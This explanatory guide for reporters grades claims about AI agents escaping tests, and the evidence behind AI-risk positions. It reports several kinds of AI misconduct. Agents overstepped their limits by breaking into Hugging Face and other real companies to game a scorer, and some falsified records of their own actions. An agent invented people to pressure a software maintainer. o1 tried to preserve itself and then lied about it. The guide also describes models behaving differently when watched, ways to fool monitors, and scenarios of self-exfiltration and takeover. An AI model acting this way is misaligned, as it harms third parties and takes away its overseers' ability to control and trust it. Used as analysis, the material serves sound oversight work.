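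The best evidence that OpenAI's agents were responsible is that OpenAI's records match Hugging Face's. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' stored files and contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials after the intrusion into its systems. Hugging Face had also found OpenAI's Artifactory address and the agents' outside storage account in its own records.

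#### Why the agents did it

Wijk and colleagues found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. OpenAI's first explanation was that they wanted to steal the test's solutions. Within hours of setting up the message board, however, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. They had also read the paper that describes ExploitGym, and they believed the scorer would check how they had obtained the flag. Some also looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and did so on a small scale in about 7% of the transcripts.

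OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the agents did all this "for no improvement on evaluation score".

#### What left OpenAI

The agents' commands reached Hugging Face, and the agents took data, code and credentials from it. The first announcement also mentioned "self-migrating command-and-control", which could easily become "self-replicating AI" in a retelling such as Andrew Yang's. Attackers use command-and-control to direct machines they have broken into. OpenAI's report describes a script on Hugging Face's workers that collected instructions and sent back results. The model that wrote the instructions was still running at OpenAI.

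The question about weights matters most for the later events. Agents attacked OpenAI's own network, and on 19 July they gained administrator access to a research cluster and some of the keys to its cloud services. An agent with that much access may be much closer to stored weights than one in a sandbox. OpenAI reports that the agents obtained keys and opened new connections to the internet, but does not report that they copied any weights. By 23 July, OpenAI had shut down the work that used this family of models and locked up the weights. It missed one little-used version, which it found and shut down on 29 July.

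#### Doubts and later disclosures

At the end of July, details were still arriving "piecemeal" (Fortune, 2026), and OpenAI was under pressure to explain how its agents had got out. Some early statements were true but easy to misread. On 21 July, OpenAI wrote that its security team had discovered the activity "internally". That was accurate for its own network, but the alert came on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face's announcement. Hugging Face also said that no tampered software had shipped, but as Dubach points out in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, this doesn't mean the agents were unable to change the software. OpenAI's report later showed that they had modified a private code repository and proposed a change, which nobody merged.

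The outside investigation has limits too. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts, each so long that they delegated much of the reading to AI agents they call "often-unreliable". OpenAI limited the investigation to events up to 13 July, which left out the attack on its own network, and it could redact anything that wasn't public. The investigators were free to say if OpenAI had removed something important, and they reported no important removals beyond those noted in the text. They did not examine how far the break-in went, so the public depends on the two companies for that information, and on CrowdStrike, a security firm that worked for OpenAI on the response.

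In September, a group of researchers that included Sydney Von Arx found that OpenAI agents had used public wikis as a message board, and then that they had attacked RubyGems, a site that distributes software, in May. In October, the Wikimedia Foundation reported edits and heavy traffic from OpenAI agents on its own sites, according to Willison (2026), who keeps a running list of such cases. The agents on the wikis were doing web research and already had some access to the web, so "broke out" describes their actions poorly. Fortune (2026) reported the wiki case alongside a warning that the written reasoning of OpenAI's next model, Astra, reveals much less about possible misbehaviour. Investigators relied heavily on the July agents' written reasoning to work out why they acted as they did.

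### A test in which escape was the task

Three months earlier, Anthropic had published a system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describing the model's abilities and risks. In one test, a simulated user told an early version of the model to try to escape a secured sandbox and message the researcher in charge. The sandbox was supposed to allow access to only a few approved services. The model found a way onto the wider internet and sent the message. It then posted details of its method on several obscure but public websites without being asked.

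"AI escapes sandbox and contacts researcher" would be accurate, but it leaves out that the model was instructed to do so. The escape is evidence of what the model can do. Only the posting is evidence of what it tends to do unasked, and it was a fairly small act compared with the escape. Anthropic did not report that the model had reached its own weights.

### Tests that were online by mistake

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes three incidents in 141,006 test runs. In each, a model had to find a flag on a fictional network. Its instructions described a simulation without internet access and set no limits on where it could look, but the machines were online. Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside firm whose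 test environment it used.

Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its fictional target's name and got into a database with several hundred rows of production data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed in the hour or so before the site's security systems took it down. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped after identifying the company as real. The two victims Anthropic had reached by then had not noticed anything.

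In July, Anthropic judged these incidents to be "closer to a harness and operational failure" than an alignment failure, in which models don't behave as their developers intend, because the models had been misinformed. In September, it changed its mind and disclosed a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into third parties' systems. Anthropic's first search had missed this incident, which came to light while staff were collecting transcripts for METR. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious.

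Anthropic's researchers restarted the Mythos 5 run from various points and changed the evidence the model saw. Clearer signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to mention possible harm, but hardly changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. The researchers concluded that its reasoning was biased towards continuing the task. They also reran the internal model, whose decision to stop had given Anthropic some optimism in July. It kept attacking in most of the reruns.

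Anthropic admitted that it had based overly strong claims about Claude's beliefs on what Claude had written. Reporters should also be careful when they quote a model's reasoning, whether the quotation reads as a claim of innocence or as plotting.

Anthropic stated that Claude had not exfiltrated itself in any of the first three incidents, and it reported no loss of weights in the fourth.

Tests at Irregular also went wrong for other developers. On 5 August, Meta confirmed that its Muse Spark model had exploited a flaw in another company's systems after Irregular mistakenly left a test online. CNN (2026) quotes an unnamed source who blamed a rare "issue in the setup". The same day, OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had attacked a real website during a misconfigured Irregular test, again because the site shared a name with a fictional target.

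Google's case became public only on 18 September, after The Wall Street Journal asked about it. Gemini had broken into three companies in May, during another Irregular test. It guessed passwords in one case and used credentials from a public repository in the other two. Google had known since July, but told the newspaper that the incidents didn't warrant disclosure because Gemini caused no harm and stopped each time it determined that the company was real. Neither Meta nor Google has reported that any model weights left its systems.

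A reporter who cites the Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and Google cases as four separate signs that models are escaping may be counting one testing firm's problems four times. Each model's behavior once it was online is separate and more informative evidence.

### A test that was online on purpose

The UK case began when AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July. AISI had run hacking challenges 122 times with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

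In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It posed as several invented people to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm but acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

AISI deliberately gave the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters, so the agents had no barrier to break. AISI says that this was not a sandbox escape and that no agent tried to break out into AISI's other systems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also separates the case from the misconfigured tests for this reason.

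The instructions also contributed. Nobody had told the agents to leave real people alone, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe the challenge had no legitimate solution. The faulty prompt can't be the whole explanation, because some agents went out of bounds even when they had what they needed to solve the challenge properly.

| Case | How the agents got online | What they did outside | Did weights leave? |
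|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, disclosed April | Broke through network limits, as instructed | Sent a message as asked; published its method unasked | None reported |
| OpenAI and Hugging Face, July | Exploited an unknown flaw in a package service | Broke into Hugging Face and took data, code and credentials | None reported |
| Anthropic's four incidents, disclosed July and September | Testers had left a connection open by mistake | Broke into real organisations' systems | Not in the first three, according to Anthropic; none reported in the fourth |
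| AISI, July | Testers gave them access | Tried to plant malicious code and deceive people | None reported |
| Meta, disclosed August | Testers had left a connection open by mistake | Broke into one company | None reported |
| OpenAI's test at Irregular, disclosed August | Testers had left a connection open by mistake | Attacked one website | None reported |
| Google, disclosed September | Through an Irregular test; cause unclear | Broke into three companies | None reported |

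### "Escaped", "went rogue" or "badly run"?

People who agree on these facts still argue about what to call them, because each wording puts the blame somewhere else.

"Escaped" suits the Hugging Face case because OpenAI had built a barrier, which stopped at least one agent's attempt to get online, and the agents then got past it using a previously unknown flaw. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) correctly distinguishes that flaw from the configuration errors at Meta and Anthropic. The headline of Chan (2026), *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage*, would fit OpenAI's agents better than Claude, which used access that a configuration error had left open. Even for OpenAI, "escaped its test environment" is better than "escaped", which may suggest that a model is loose on the internet.

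The claim that a model "went rogue" is harder to judge. Fatimah (2026), in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*, attributes the idea to OpenAI, but the company's statement of 21 July doesn't use the phrase. There is still a good case for using it, because nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face. One wrote that doing so was "arguably unauthorized", and another set aside similar doubts when a fellow agent posted "GO". Some stopped their own tasks to gather access for the group, while a few refused to take part. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* applies the phrase to the UK case, where an agent deceived real people although nobody had suggested it.

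The objection to "rogue" is that it suggests an AI with plans of its own. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task in its incidents, and OpenAI described its models as "hyperfocused" on solving the test. Even the agents that worked for the group were mostly trying to beat the scorer. The term is defensible if it means that agents overstepped their limits without orders, but many readers will take it to mean that they had turned against their developers, which is misleading.

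"Misconfigured test" is the most exact description of most of the Irregular cases. Anthropic believes its incidents would not have happened if the environments had been cut off as intended. But an open connection explains only how a model reached a real company, not why it attacked. Google says Gemini stopped when it realised its targets were real. Opus 4.7, however, recognised a real company and carried on in all four of its runs. The tasks differed and these weren't controlled comparisons, but a wrong network setting can't by itself explain why one model stopped and the other continued.

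Those who prefer "management failure" point out that people made every decision that allowed the July attack. OpenAI chose to test hacking ability with safeguards off and a shared service within reach, and it resumed testing without understanding earlier warnings. It had software that monitors models' reasoning but did not run it on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the software's current version would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. In an August letter about the Meta case, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) called such misconfigurations "unacceptable when the stakes are this high" and urged federal containment rules.

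Unlike "rogue", this wording keeps responsibility with people who can answer for it. But it can make the models sound like ordinary faulty equipment. OpenAI had just rebuilt its package service and closed the holes it knew about, and the agents found new ones within two days.

A reporter can describe an incident accurately without settling whether the model "escaped". For example, a reporter could write "OpenAI's agents broke through the controls on a hacking test and into Hugging Face's systems" or "Claude attacked real companies over a connection that testers had left open by mistake".

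## Ranking a risk and naming the evidence each side needs

An accurate account of an incident doesn't tell readers how worried to be. Experts who assess an AI risk usually ask about four things separately:

- Ability: can the model do it at all?
- Inclination: does the model tend to do it when nobody asks?
- Opportunity: do the model's surroundings allow it?
- Size of harm: how bad would the result be, and could anyone undo it?

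A model causes harm by itself only when it has the ability, inclination and opportunity to do so. A person can also supply the inclination by ordering the model to cause harm.

Evidence about one of these is rarely evidence about another. Claude Mythos Preview's instructed sandbox escape demonstrated an ability, while the open connections in the misconfigured tests only created an opportunity. Inclination is the hardest to measure, because tests can miss a rare tendency that matters a great deal in a popular product. If a model misbehaves in one run out of 100,000, a test of a few hundred runs will almost certainly not show it, but a product with ten million runs a day will have about 100 cases daily.

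### The model that "copied itself"

In July 2025, a viral post on X claimed that OpenAI's o1 model had tried to copy itself to external servers when threatened with shutdown, and then denied it. NewsX reproduced the post. The Express Tribune attributed the story to "internal reports" and said OpenAI had not formally commented. But OpenAI (2024) had published the result seven months earlier, in the o1 system card.

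The result came from tests in which Apollo Research gave o1 a command line, a task and a goal, then let it discover that its developers or users wanted something else. Transformer's *OpenAI's new model tried to avoid being shut down* quotes a typical prompt, in which Apollo told the model to maximise the number of protected areas for endangered species and added, "Make sure you achieve YOUR goal at all cost." In the copying test, o1 then found memos in which its supposed developers called it misaligned and said a new model would replace it.

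In 2% of cases, o1 tried to copy what OpenAI called its "weights" over the new model. The files were stand-ins, and o1 never had access to its real weights.

| What o1 did | Told to pursue its goal strongly | Merely given a goal |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to switch off monitoring | 5% | 1% or less |
| Tried to copy its "weights" | 2% | 0% |
| Secretly altered data | 19% | 6% |

OpenAI also reported that o1 denied its actions or gave false explanations in 99% of follow-up interviews. That figure covers only runs in which o1 had already misbehaved, so it isn't o1's overall rate of lying.

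Transformer left the prompt out of its original article. A day later, it added a long correction and an apology, which also made the best case for taking the result seriously. Apollo told o1 to achieve a goal no matter what, but never told it to copy itself or avoid oversight. Ordinary users will sooner or later write similar prompts, and Gemini 1.5 tried to copy itself even without that wording. Apollo also pointed out that a model could do real harm even if, as some critics argued, it was only playing the evil AI of science fiction.

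Even so, Apollo described these as tests of ability. They showed that o1 could work out that preserving itself would help it reach a goal. They are weak evidence that o1 was inclined to preserve itself, because the instructions pushed it so strongly toward its goal, and they are no evidence that it could have stolen its real weights. Apollo thought a catastrophe was unlikely because o1 wasn't a capable enough agent. A fair summary is that o1, told to pursue its goal at all costs, tried to copy decoy weights in 2% of test runs.

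Another Apollo result makes any test of a model's inclinations harder to trust. In 37% of scenarios, o1 followed its developers' goal when it believed it was being evaluated, but switched to its own goal when it believed it was in real use with little oversight. In later work with Apollo, OpenAI found that models from three companies deliberately withheld or distorted information relevant to a task. Those results also came from scenarios that researchers built for testing.

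### Testing inclination without tipping off the model

Much of the newer research is about whether training itself creates bad inclinations. In reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores a model's attempts, and training strengthens whatever scored well. A model could learn to do what its developers want or whatever the grader rewards. As long as the grader rewards the right things, nobody can tell from watching the model which it learned.

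Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to separate them in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a training run that included no safety training, and made two copies of each. They trained one copy on thousands of invented memos, articles and transcripts in which the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

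The researchers measured the gap between the copies:

gap = rate of broken promises when the grader rewards finishing − rate when the grader rewards honesty

The gap grew from 16 percentage points (40% − 24%) in the early version of o3 to 78 points (87% − 9%) in the late version. Continued training made the model much more responsive to what it believed the grader would reward, even against its developers' wishes.

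The team used documents because a capable model may recognise a preference stated in the prompt as a test. They also checked the method on three models they had trained to please the grader, the users or OpenAI's leadership. On a set of short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model had been trained to please.

The study is limited because the team mostly tested programming tasks, and the versions of o3 had not been given the training that is supposed to prevent such behaviour. Both sets of documents also made the early version more honest than before, so the gap between the two rates is more informative than either rate alone. The study did not measure whether the models were inclined to replicate. A model that chases scores has a reason to copy itself only if copying would raise its score. But chasing scores can still lead to serious trouble, as it did at Hugging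 Face in July.

### Unreleased models inside four companies

METR's *Progress Report*, published in May 2026, examines whether the most capable models in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a set of agents that run autonomously without human knowledge or permission. It concludes that agents plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a minimal rogue deployment, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it going against a determined effort to shut it down.

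"Motive" here means the narrow aim of finishing a task, or appearing to. METR found that agents facing very hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to do this. Wiblin (2026), a presenter at the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, gives examples from the study. Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of its attempts at one especially hard programming task. On another task, it was supposed to use GPT-3.5 through an account that had no credit left. It noted that the scorer checked only the output, and used a free AI model it found online instead. An agent might similarly start a rogue deployment to get the computing power it needs to finish a task. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power. METR put little weight on staged demonstrations of misbehaviour, and most people would describe the o1 test as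 one.

To study opportunity, METR's David Rein spent three weeks inside Anthropic, imagining he was a malicious Claude. He found that the usual way of starting long cloud jobs could leave enough unmonitored computing power to run roughly one copy of a leading model. Simple tricks also fooled the software that monitored the agents. But the models were bad at exploiting such gaps. Rein wrote up 16 strategies that would work against the monitoring and 16 that wouldn't, and the best models did little better than chance at telling them apart. Some models tried to hide messages in Base64, a standard encoding that the monitoring models can read as easily as plain text. Rein estimated that Anthropic would catch a rogue Claude within days, or weeks at most.

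Accessing the weights would have been harder. According to Wiblin, Anthropic and OpenAI required two people to approve access. Google DeepMind planned a similar rule, and Meta had none that Wiblin knew of.

METR tested the defences from the inside only at Anthropic, so it has less evidence about opportunity at the other three companies. "Plausibly" is also a judgement about what agents could have done, since METR didn't report finding an actual rogue deployment. Wiblin leaves the word out of his summary and says that models now have "the means, the motive, and the opportunity". A reporter who worked only from the summary would overstate the finding.

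The study describes models from early 2026, and METR warned that sturdier rogue deployments would become much more plausible within months. In July, OpenAI was slow to discover its agents but quick to shut them down, which fits both parts of METR's finding fairly well, although OpenAI had started those agents itself for a test.

### Where the companies draw their lines

AI companies publish safety frameworks that list the abilities for which they promise stronger safeguards. None of the three best-known frameworks lists self-copying alone as one of those abilities, so anyone who claims that a model "crossed the red line for self-replication" needs to say who set that line.

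OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 sets thresholds for three "tracked categories": biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. According to The Decoder, a danger must be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or irreversible to be tracked. OpenAI put autonomous replication and adaptation among its "research categories", which don't yet meet those criteria, and was still developing tests for them. It tracks self-improvement partly because it could affect human control of AI systems. OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* has risk tiers for loss of control.

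OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for self-improvement includes a fivefold acceleration in progress from one generation of models to the next, sustained for several months. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that about three years' worth of progress could occur before that threshold is triggered. It also objects that OpenAI decides for itself whether the threshold has been reached, and that terms such as "several months" are too vague to measure. It proposes stopping when models can succeed half the time at tasks that take a person two months, as measured by an independent body. That limit would be easier to check, but success at long tasks measures the speed of AI research only indirectly.

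Anthropic uses a factor of two instead of five. It also had a threshold for autonomous replication until October 2024, when it turned the threshold into a checkpoint that leads to further evaluation. Google DeepMind's first framework, from May 2024, had a threshold for a model that could acquire resources and run copies of itself on rented hardware. By September 2025, the company was instead watching for a model with enough situational awareness and stealth that Google could no longer rule out the model seriously undermining human control.

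The phrase "cannot rule out" is easy to misreport. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities under its framework. That is a reason to add safeguards, but it is a weaker claim than saying that a model has demonstrated those capabilities.

A large international group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio published the second International AI Safety Report in February 2026. The report found early signs of the abilities that a loss of control would require, but not at a level that would make one possible. It also described wide disagreement among experts about how likely a loss of control is. Anyone who quotes the report should give its date, because it came out before the summer's intrusions.

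### A four-step scale

Reporters need something simpler than a company framework. This scale ranks the evidence for a claim:

| Step | Criteria | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Observed in the world | It happened to real systems whose owners had not agreed to it, and the victim or an investigator has records of it | AI agents broke into Hugging Face |
| 2. Shown under realistic conditions | Researchers produced it with software and settings that people actually use, and left the hard steps in | A text worm spread between unmodified OpenClaw assistants |
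| 3. Shown only under simplified conditions | Researchers planted weaknesses, removed a step or left out defences | An open-weight model copied itself between deliberately weak servers |
| 4. Argued from trends or theory | Nobody has produced it, and the case rests on extrapolation or reasoning | A superintelligent AI takes control from humanity |

Evidence at step 1 or 2 usually justifies calling a risk "operational". Step 3 evidence suggests a possible near-term risk, and step 4 evidence suggests a remote scenario. Each part of a claim needs its own rank. For example, "AI agents are breaking into companies and copying themselves across the internet" combines a statement that has step 1 evidence with one that so far has only step 3 evidence.

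*The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) makes a typical step 4 argument on behalf of MIRI. It argues that AI won't stop at human ability, that a far more capable system would very probably pursue goals, that these would very probably be the wrong goals, and that building such a system would therefore be lethal. A reader can test this argument by looking for its weakest premise, but can't settle it by asking for an incident report, because a disaster of this kind might leave no survivors to report it.

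A risk on a low step can still be serious. Before July 1945, an atomic explosion existed only in physicists' calculations. Some of those physicists had also worried that such an explosion might ignite the atmosphere, but better calculations gave them good grounds to dismiss the idea. Both claims were on step 4, and they differed only in the quality of the reasoning behind them.

#### Preparing before the evidence is in

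The main argument for preparing early is that defences take months or years to build, and nobody can recall a model's weights once they have spread. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued for laws that first require transparency, so that governments can base stricter rules on what they learn. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* replies that Amodei also expects "powerful AI" within one or two years, which leaves little time for governments to act in stages.

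On the other side, Amodei warns that rules written too soon may become "safety theater", and laws are hard to repeal. People who prepare for a danger they don't yet understand may also build the wrong defence, using money that could have reduced present harms.

Part of this disagreement can be put as a sum. Preparing is worthwhile when the probability of the harm is greater than

cost of preparing / (size of the harm × share of it that preparing would prevent)

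A measure that costs $10 million and would prevent half of a $2 billion loss pays for itself if the probability of that loss is above 1%. Cheap measures that also stop ordinary criminals, such as installing updates and dividing up networks, easily pass this test. An expensive measure against a step 4 risk is much harder to judge, because every number in the calculation is a guess.

### Three positions

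#### Takeover within three years

Paul Christiano helped invent the technique of training models on people's ratings of their answers, and he recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Field (2026) reports in *'Sock puppets'* that he told a Toronto audience in November 2026 that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". By takeover, he means that AI systems pursuing their own goals "call the shots" and that people can no longer stop them. Wells (2026) quotes that definition in *Driverless*, under a subheading with the claim that AI will "probably kill most of us". In the opening passage that Wells quotes, Christiano said only that many people were reasonably likely to die if a takeover happened. Anyone repeating the stronger claim would need to find support for it in one of his three lectures.

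Christiano's figures depend on conditions that headlines tend to omit. Speaking as a private citizen, he told Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that the risk over the next year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and significantly higher if developers went full speed ahead. He also saw perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slowed down. The figure in EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026) assumes that laboratories fail to take proactive steps. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, likewise gives a 50% chance of a disastrous outcome if laboratories proceed as fast as they can.

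The argument is that AI is taking over more of the work of AI research, which could speed up progress until the systems are far more capable than people. Developers would probably lose control of them along the way. Slowing down then would be difficult, because a rival could steal the models or the methods and carry on. Häggström (2026), in *Timelines are getting crazy short*, paraphrases the scenario as one in which a swarm of agents takes over the company that built it, copies itself out of the company's systems and spreads through the internet's infrastructure in billions of copies. Self-exfiltration and replication are therefore only two of the steps in this scenario, and the experiments so far cover them under much easier conditions.

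Some of Christiano's evidence is at step 1, including the agent that invented people to pressure a software maintainer during the AISI tests. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) also reports Christiano's claim that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got inside both OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems, and his point that the two companies' models had produced hundreds of mathematical results in about a month. The takeover itself remains at step 4. Christiano wants companies to stop improving their training algorithms until their security is better, and he concedes that few people share this view.

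#### Slower effects and more resilience

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, also expect AI to improve quickly and to transform society. But they think the pace of the transformation will be limited by how fast people and organisations change. Even if a model designed a drug in a day, for example, the clinical trials would still take years. Their position grew out of Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, which counts even electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies.

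They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they don't want to rely on making every model safe or keeping models out of the wrong hands. They call for a range of defences and say resilience, society's ability to absorb and recover from harm, is the most neglected.

Their disagreement with Christiano is largely about one measurable question. They see a widening gap between AI's rapid progress on tasks whose results are easy to check and its slower progress on open-ended tasks. Mathematical proofs are easy to check, so even hundreds of them wouldn't show that AI can run a research programme. When Kapoor and colleagues had leading agents do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the resulting papers. METR similarly found that agents inside the four companies were strong on checkable work and weak on strategy and stealth. Skorburg (2026), in *Will AI Harm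 Us?*, argues that this kind of unreliability protects against a takeover for now, but expects the gap to close eventually.

The argument that slow organisations delay AI's effects works better for benefits than for attacks. A hospital has to decide to adopt a diagnostic model, but OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face without its permission. Slow organisations may even make attacks easier if they put off installing security updates. The argument applies somewhat better to a full takeover, which would require much more than breaking into computers.

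#### Human misuse first

Many people in security and technology worry more about what humans will do with AI. Jeff Watkins told Live Science that self-replicating models were probably less urgent than ransomware, stolen passwords and ordinary software flaws. In the same article, Antoine Casanova-Mazet, who works on AI adoption at a business school, called Palisade's replicating agent "a worm with a planner attached". He was more struck by how fast the success rate of Anthropic's models on that test had risen, from 6% to 81% in a year.

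In *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, Franzen (2026) says his greatest fear is that some people will use AI to oppress and kill others. He wrote after a series of public warnings in September, including an Anthropic researcher's personal estimate of a more than 10% chance of AI causing human extinction within a decade.

The "misuse first" position needs the fewest assumptions. Criminals already have the inclination to do harm and find opportunities every day, so AI only has to add ability. But Watkins and Casanova-Mazet were speaking in the spring, before agents carried out a serious intrusion in July that no human had ordered. "Misuse first" is now a claim that misuse is the larger danger, and no longer a reason to ignore agents that act without orders. Many defences also work against both dangers, because a server that keeps out a criminal's agent will usually keep out a disobedient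 one.

#### What would change each position

| Position | Would strengthen it | Would weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover within three years | Agents run open-ended research without people, and progress keeps accelerating over several generations of models; agents evade an active investigation; score-chasing survives safety training | Research speeds up once and then levels off; new models still fail at strategy and stealth; safety training reliably removes score-chasing |
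| Slower effects and resilience | Reviewers go on rejecting AI research as models improve; organisations take years to change how they work; defenders contain intrusions quickly | Agents' open-ended research passes expert review; AI causes major damage to organisations that never adopted it |
| Human misuse first | Investigators trace most serious AI-assisted attacks to people who ordered them | Attacks that nobody ordered become more frequent, or do more damage than crime |

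Better security at the AI companies isn't in the table. It would lower the risk Christiano describes without showing that his reasoning was wrong.

### How far one piece of evidence should move anyone

Bayes' rule gives the size of the step from an old opinion to a new one:

new odds = old odds × how much likelier the evidence is if the claim is true

Suppose a reporter hears that an AI worm is spreading between companies and gives the claim odds of 1 to 50, or about 2%. Ten more websites then repeat the claim, but they would probably have done so even if it were false, so their reports multiply the odds by about 1 and hardly change them. Next, a company publishes logs showing the same unfamiliar program, with a language model inside, on a dozen of its machines. The reporter judges such logs 100 times more likely if the claim is true than if it is false, so the odds become 100 to 50, or 2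 to 1, a probability of about 67%.

The multipliers are estimates, and a reporter can multiply them together only if the pieces of evidence are independent.

The same rule applies when a search finds nothing. Suppose responders at other companies look for the program for a month without finding it. If they would have had a 90% chance of finding a real outbreak, then finding nothing is a tenth as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. The odds that the claim is true fall from 2:1 to 1:5, a probability of 17%. If the search had only a 20% chance of success, the odds fall only to 1.6:1, or 62%.

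A lack of reports is evidence against a risk when someone was looking for the problem, had the means to find it and was free to report it. METR could give some weight to what it didn't find because four companies had given it access to their internal records. The number of test runs also matters, since a model that misbehaves in none of 100 runs could still have a true misbehavior rate as high as about 3%.

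Forecasts are harder to test by waiting. On Christiano's view, superintelligence has about a one-in-three chance of arriving within a year if development doesn't slow. Suppose a sceptic says 1%, and a reader thinks the two equally likely to be right. If superintelligence arrives, the reader should become 97% confident in Christiano's view. If a year passes without it, the reader's confidence in his view should fall only to about 40%, because the chance of that outcome was 67% on his view and 99% on the sceptic's. If the companies slow down, as he wants them to, a year without superintelligence will be even weaker evidence against his view.

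## Checking one viral claim from start to verdict

Andrew Yang's claim about self-replicating code is harder to check than a completely made-up one, because some of it is true. When Yang spoke in September 2026, the public already knew that OpenAI's agents had escaped a test and broken into Hugging Face. On 4 September, *OpenAI Denies Coverup After Rogue Swarm of Agents Reportedly Targeted a Second Site* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) described agents swapping tips on an obscure German wiki. Six days later, *OpenAI's AI Agents Were Told Not To Post Online* (International Business Times, 2026) reported that researchers had found agents communicating on more than ten sites. Anyone who had followed this news had some reason to believe Yang.

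### How the claim changed as it spread

According to Comic Sands' *Andrew Yang Alleges Alarming Reason AI CEOs Actually Agreed To Slowdown* (2026), Yang gave the interview on Wednesday 16 September. He said that "the bots that got loose planted self-replicating code all over the internet", and that the internet was now unusable for testing models. He attributed this to the head of an AI laboratory, whom he did not name. The claim is therefore second-hand at best, and probably third-hand, because the head of a laboratory would probably have heard about such code from staff.

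Within two days, several outlets had altered the claim. Coin Bureau, a cryptocurrency outlet, posted on X that the code was "polluting" the data labs use to train and test models, though the sentence everyone quoted mentions only testing. International Business Times wrote that the agents "may have already altered the internet", which is less certain than Yang's statement. Its summary also replaced one laboratory chief with "some leading AI labs". Comic Sands identified the bots as OpenAI's and presented the code as the real reason the heads of AI companies had agreed to a slowdown.

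Yang may have said some of this elsewhere in the interview, so a reporter needs the full CNBC recording. The recording would also show whether Yang talked about air-gapped testing, which isn't in the quoted sentence. If a retelling includes laboratories moving their tests onto air-gapped machines, a reporter needs evidence that Yang said so and separate evidence that a laboratory did it.

No public confirmation from a laboratory has come to light, and neither has a correction from Yang.

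### Six statements and the evidence for each

With the slowdown included, the claim contains six statements:

1. AI agents reached the open internet in July.
2. They left material there.
3. The material copies itself.
4. It is widespread.
5. The internet is therefore unusable for testing models.
6. This is why the heads of AI companies backed a slowdown.

Nobody needs Yang's word for the agents' access to the internet, because OpenAI has admitted it and Hugging Face's records match OpenAI's.

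There is also good evidence that the agents left material behind. According to OpenAI's technical report, they sent results through public paste sites, where anyone can post text, and kept files in someone else's account on a storage service. In one case, they encrypted a private 16-megabyte archive of test material, split it into five parts and uploaded them to a public dataset. Some of what they put online was code or commands. The script that controlled Hugging Face's machines checked a public dataset for new commands every five seconds. "Planted code" therefore fairly describes part of what happened. OpenAI later began preserving the files in the storage account as evidence and taking them offline.

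The evidence doesn't support the "self-replicating" part of the claim. In OpenAI's account, the agents exploited Hugging Face's systems to get their script running on more machines. OpenAI doesn't describe the script copying itself to any of them. The closest thing to self-replication happened inside OpenAI's own network on 19 July, when agents running on a different model found keys and code that earlier agents had left in the package service and used them to regain administrator access. It is worrying that the keys and code were still useful to other agents days later, but an agent had to find the code and run it.

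The researchers counted more than ten sites where agents communicated, not the number of infected computers. That count doesn't support "widespread" or "all over the internet".

The people who test models can say whether the internet has become unusable for testing. In late August, OpenAI wrote that some of its research was slowly resuming under tighter controls. It blamed the July intrusion on the models' behaviour, flaws in its package service and monitoring it had not switched on, not on anything agents had left on the web. Many tests don't need the internet, so even a badly polluted web wouldn't stop them.

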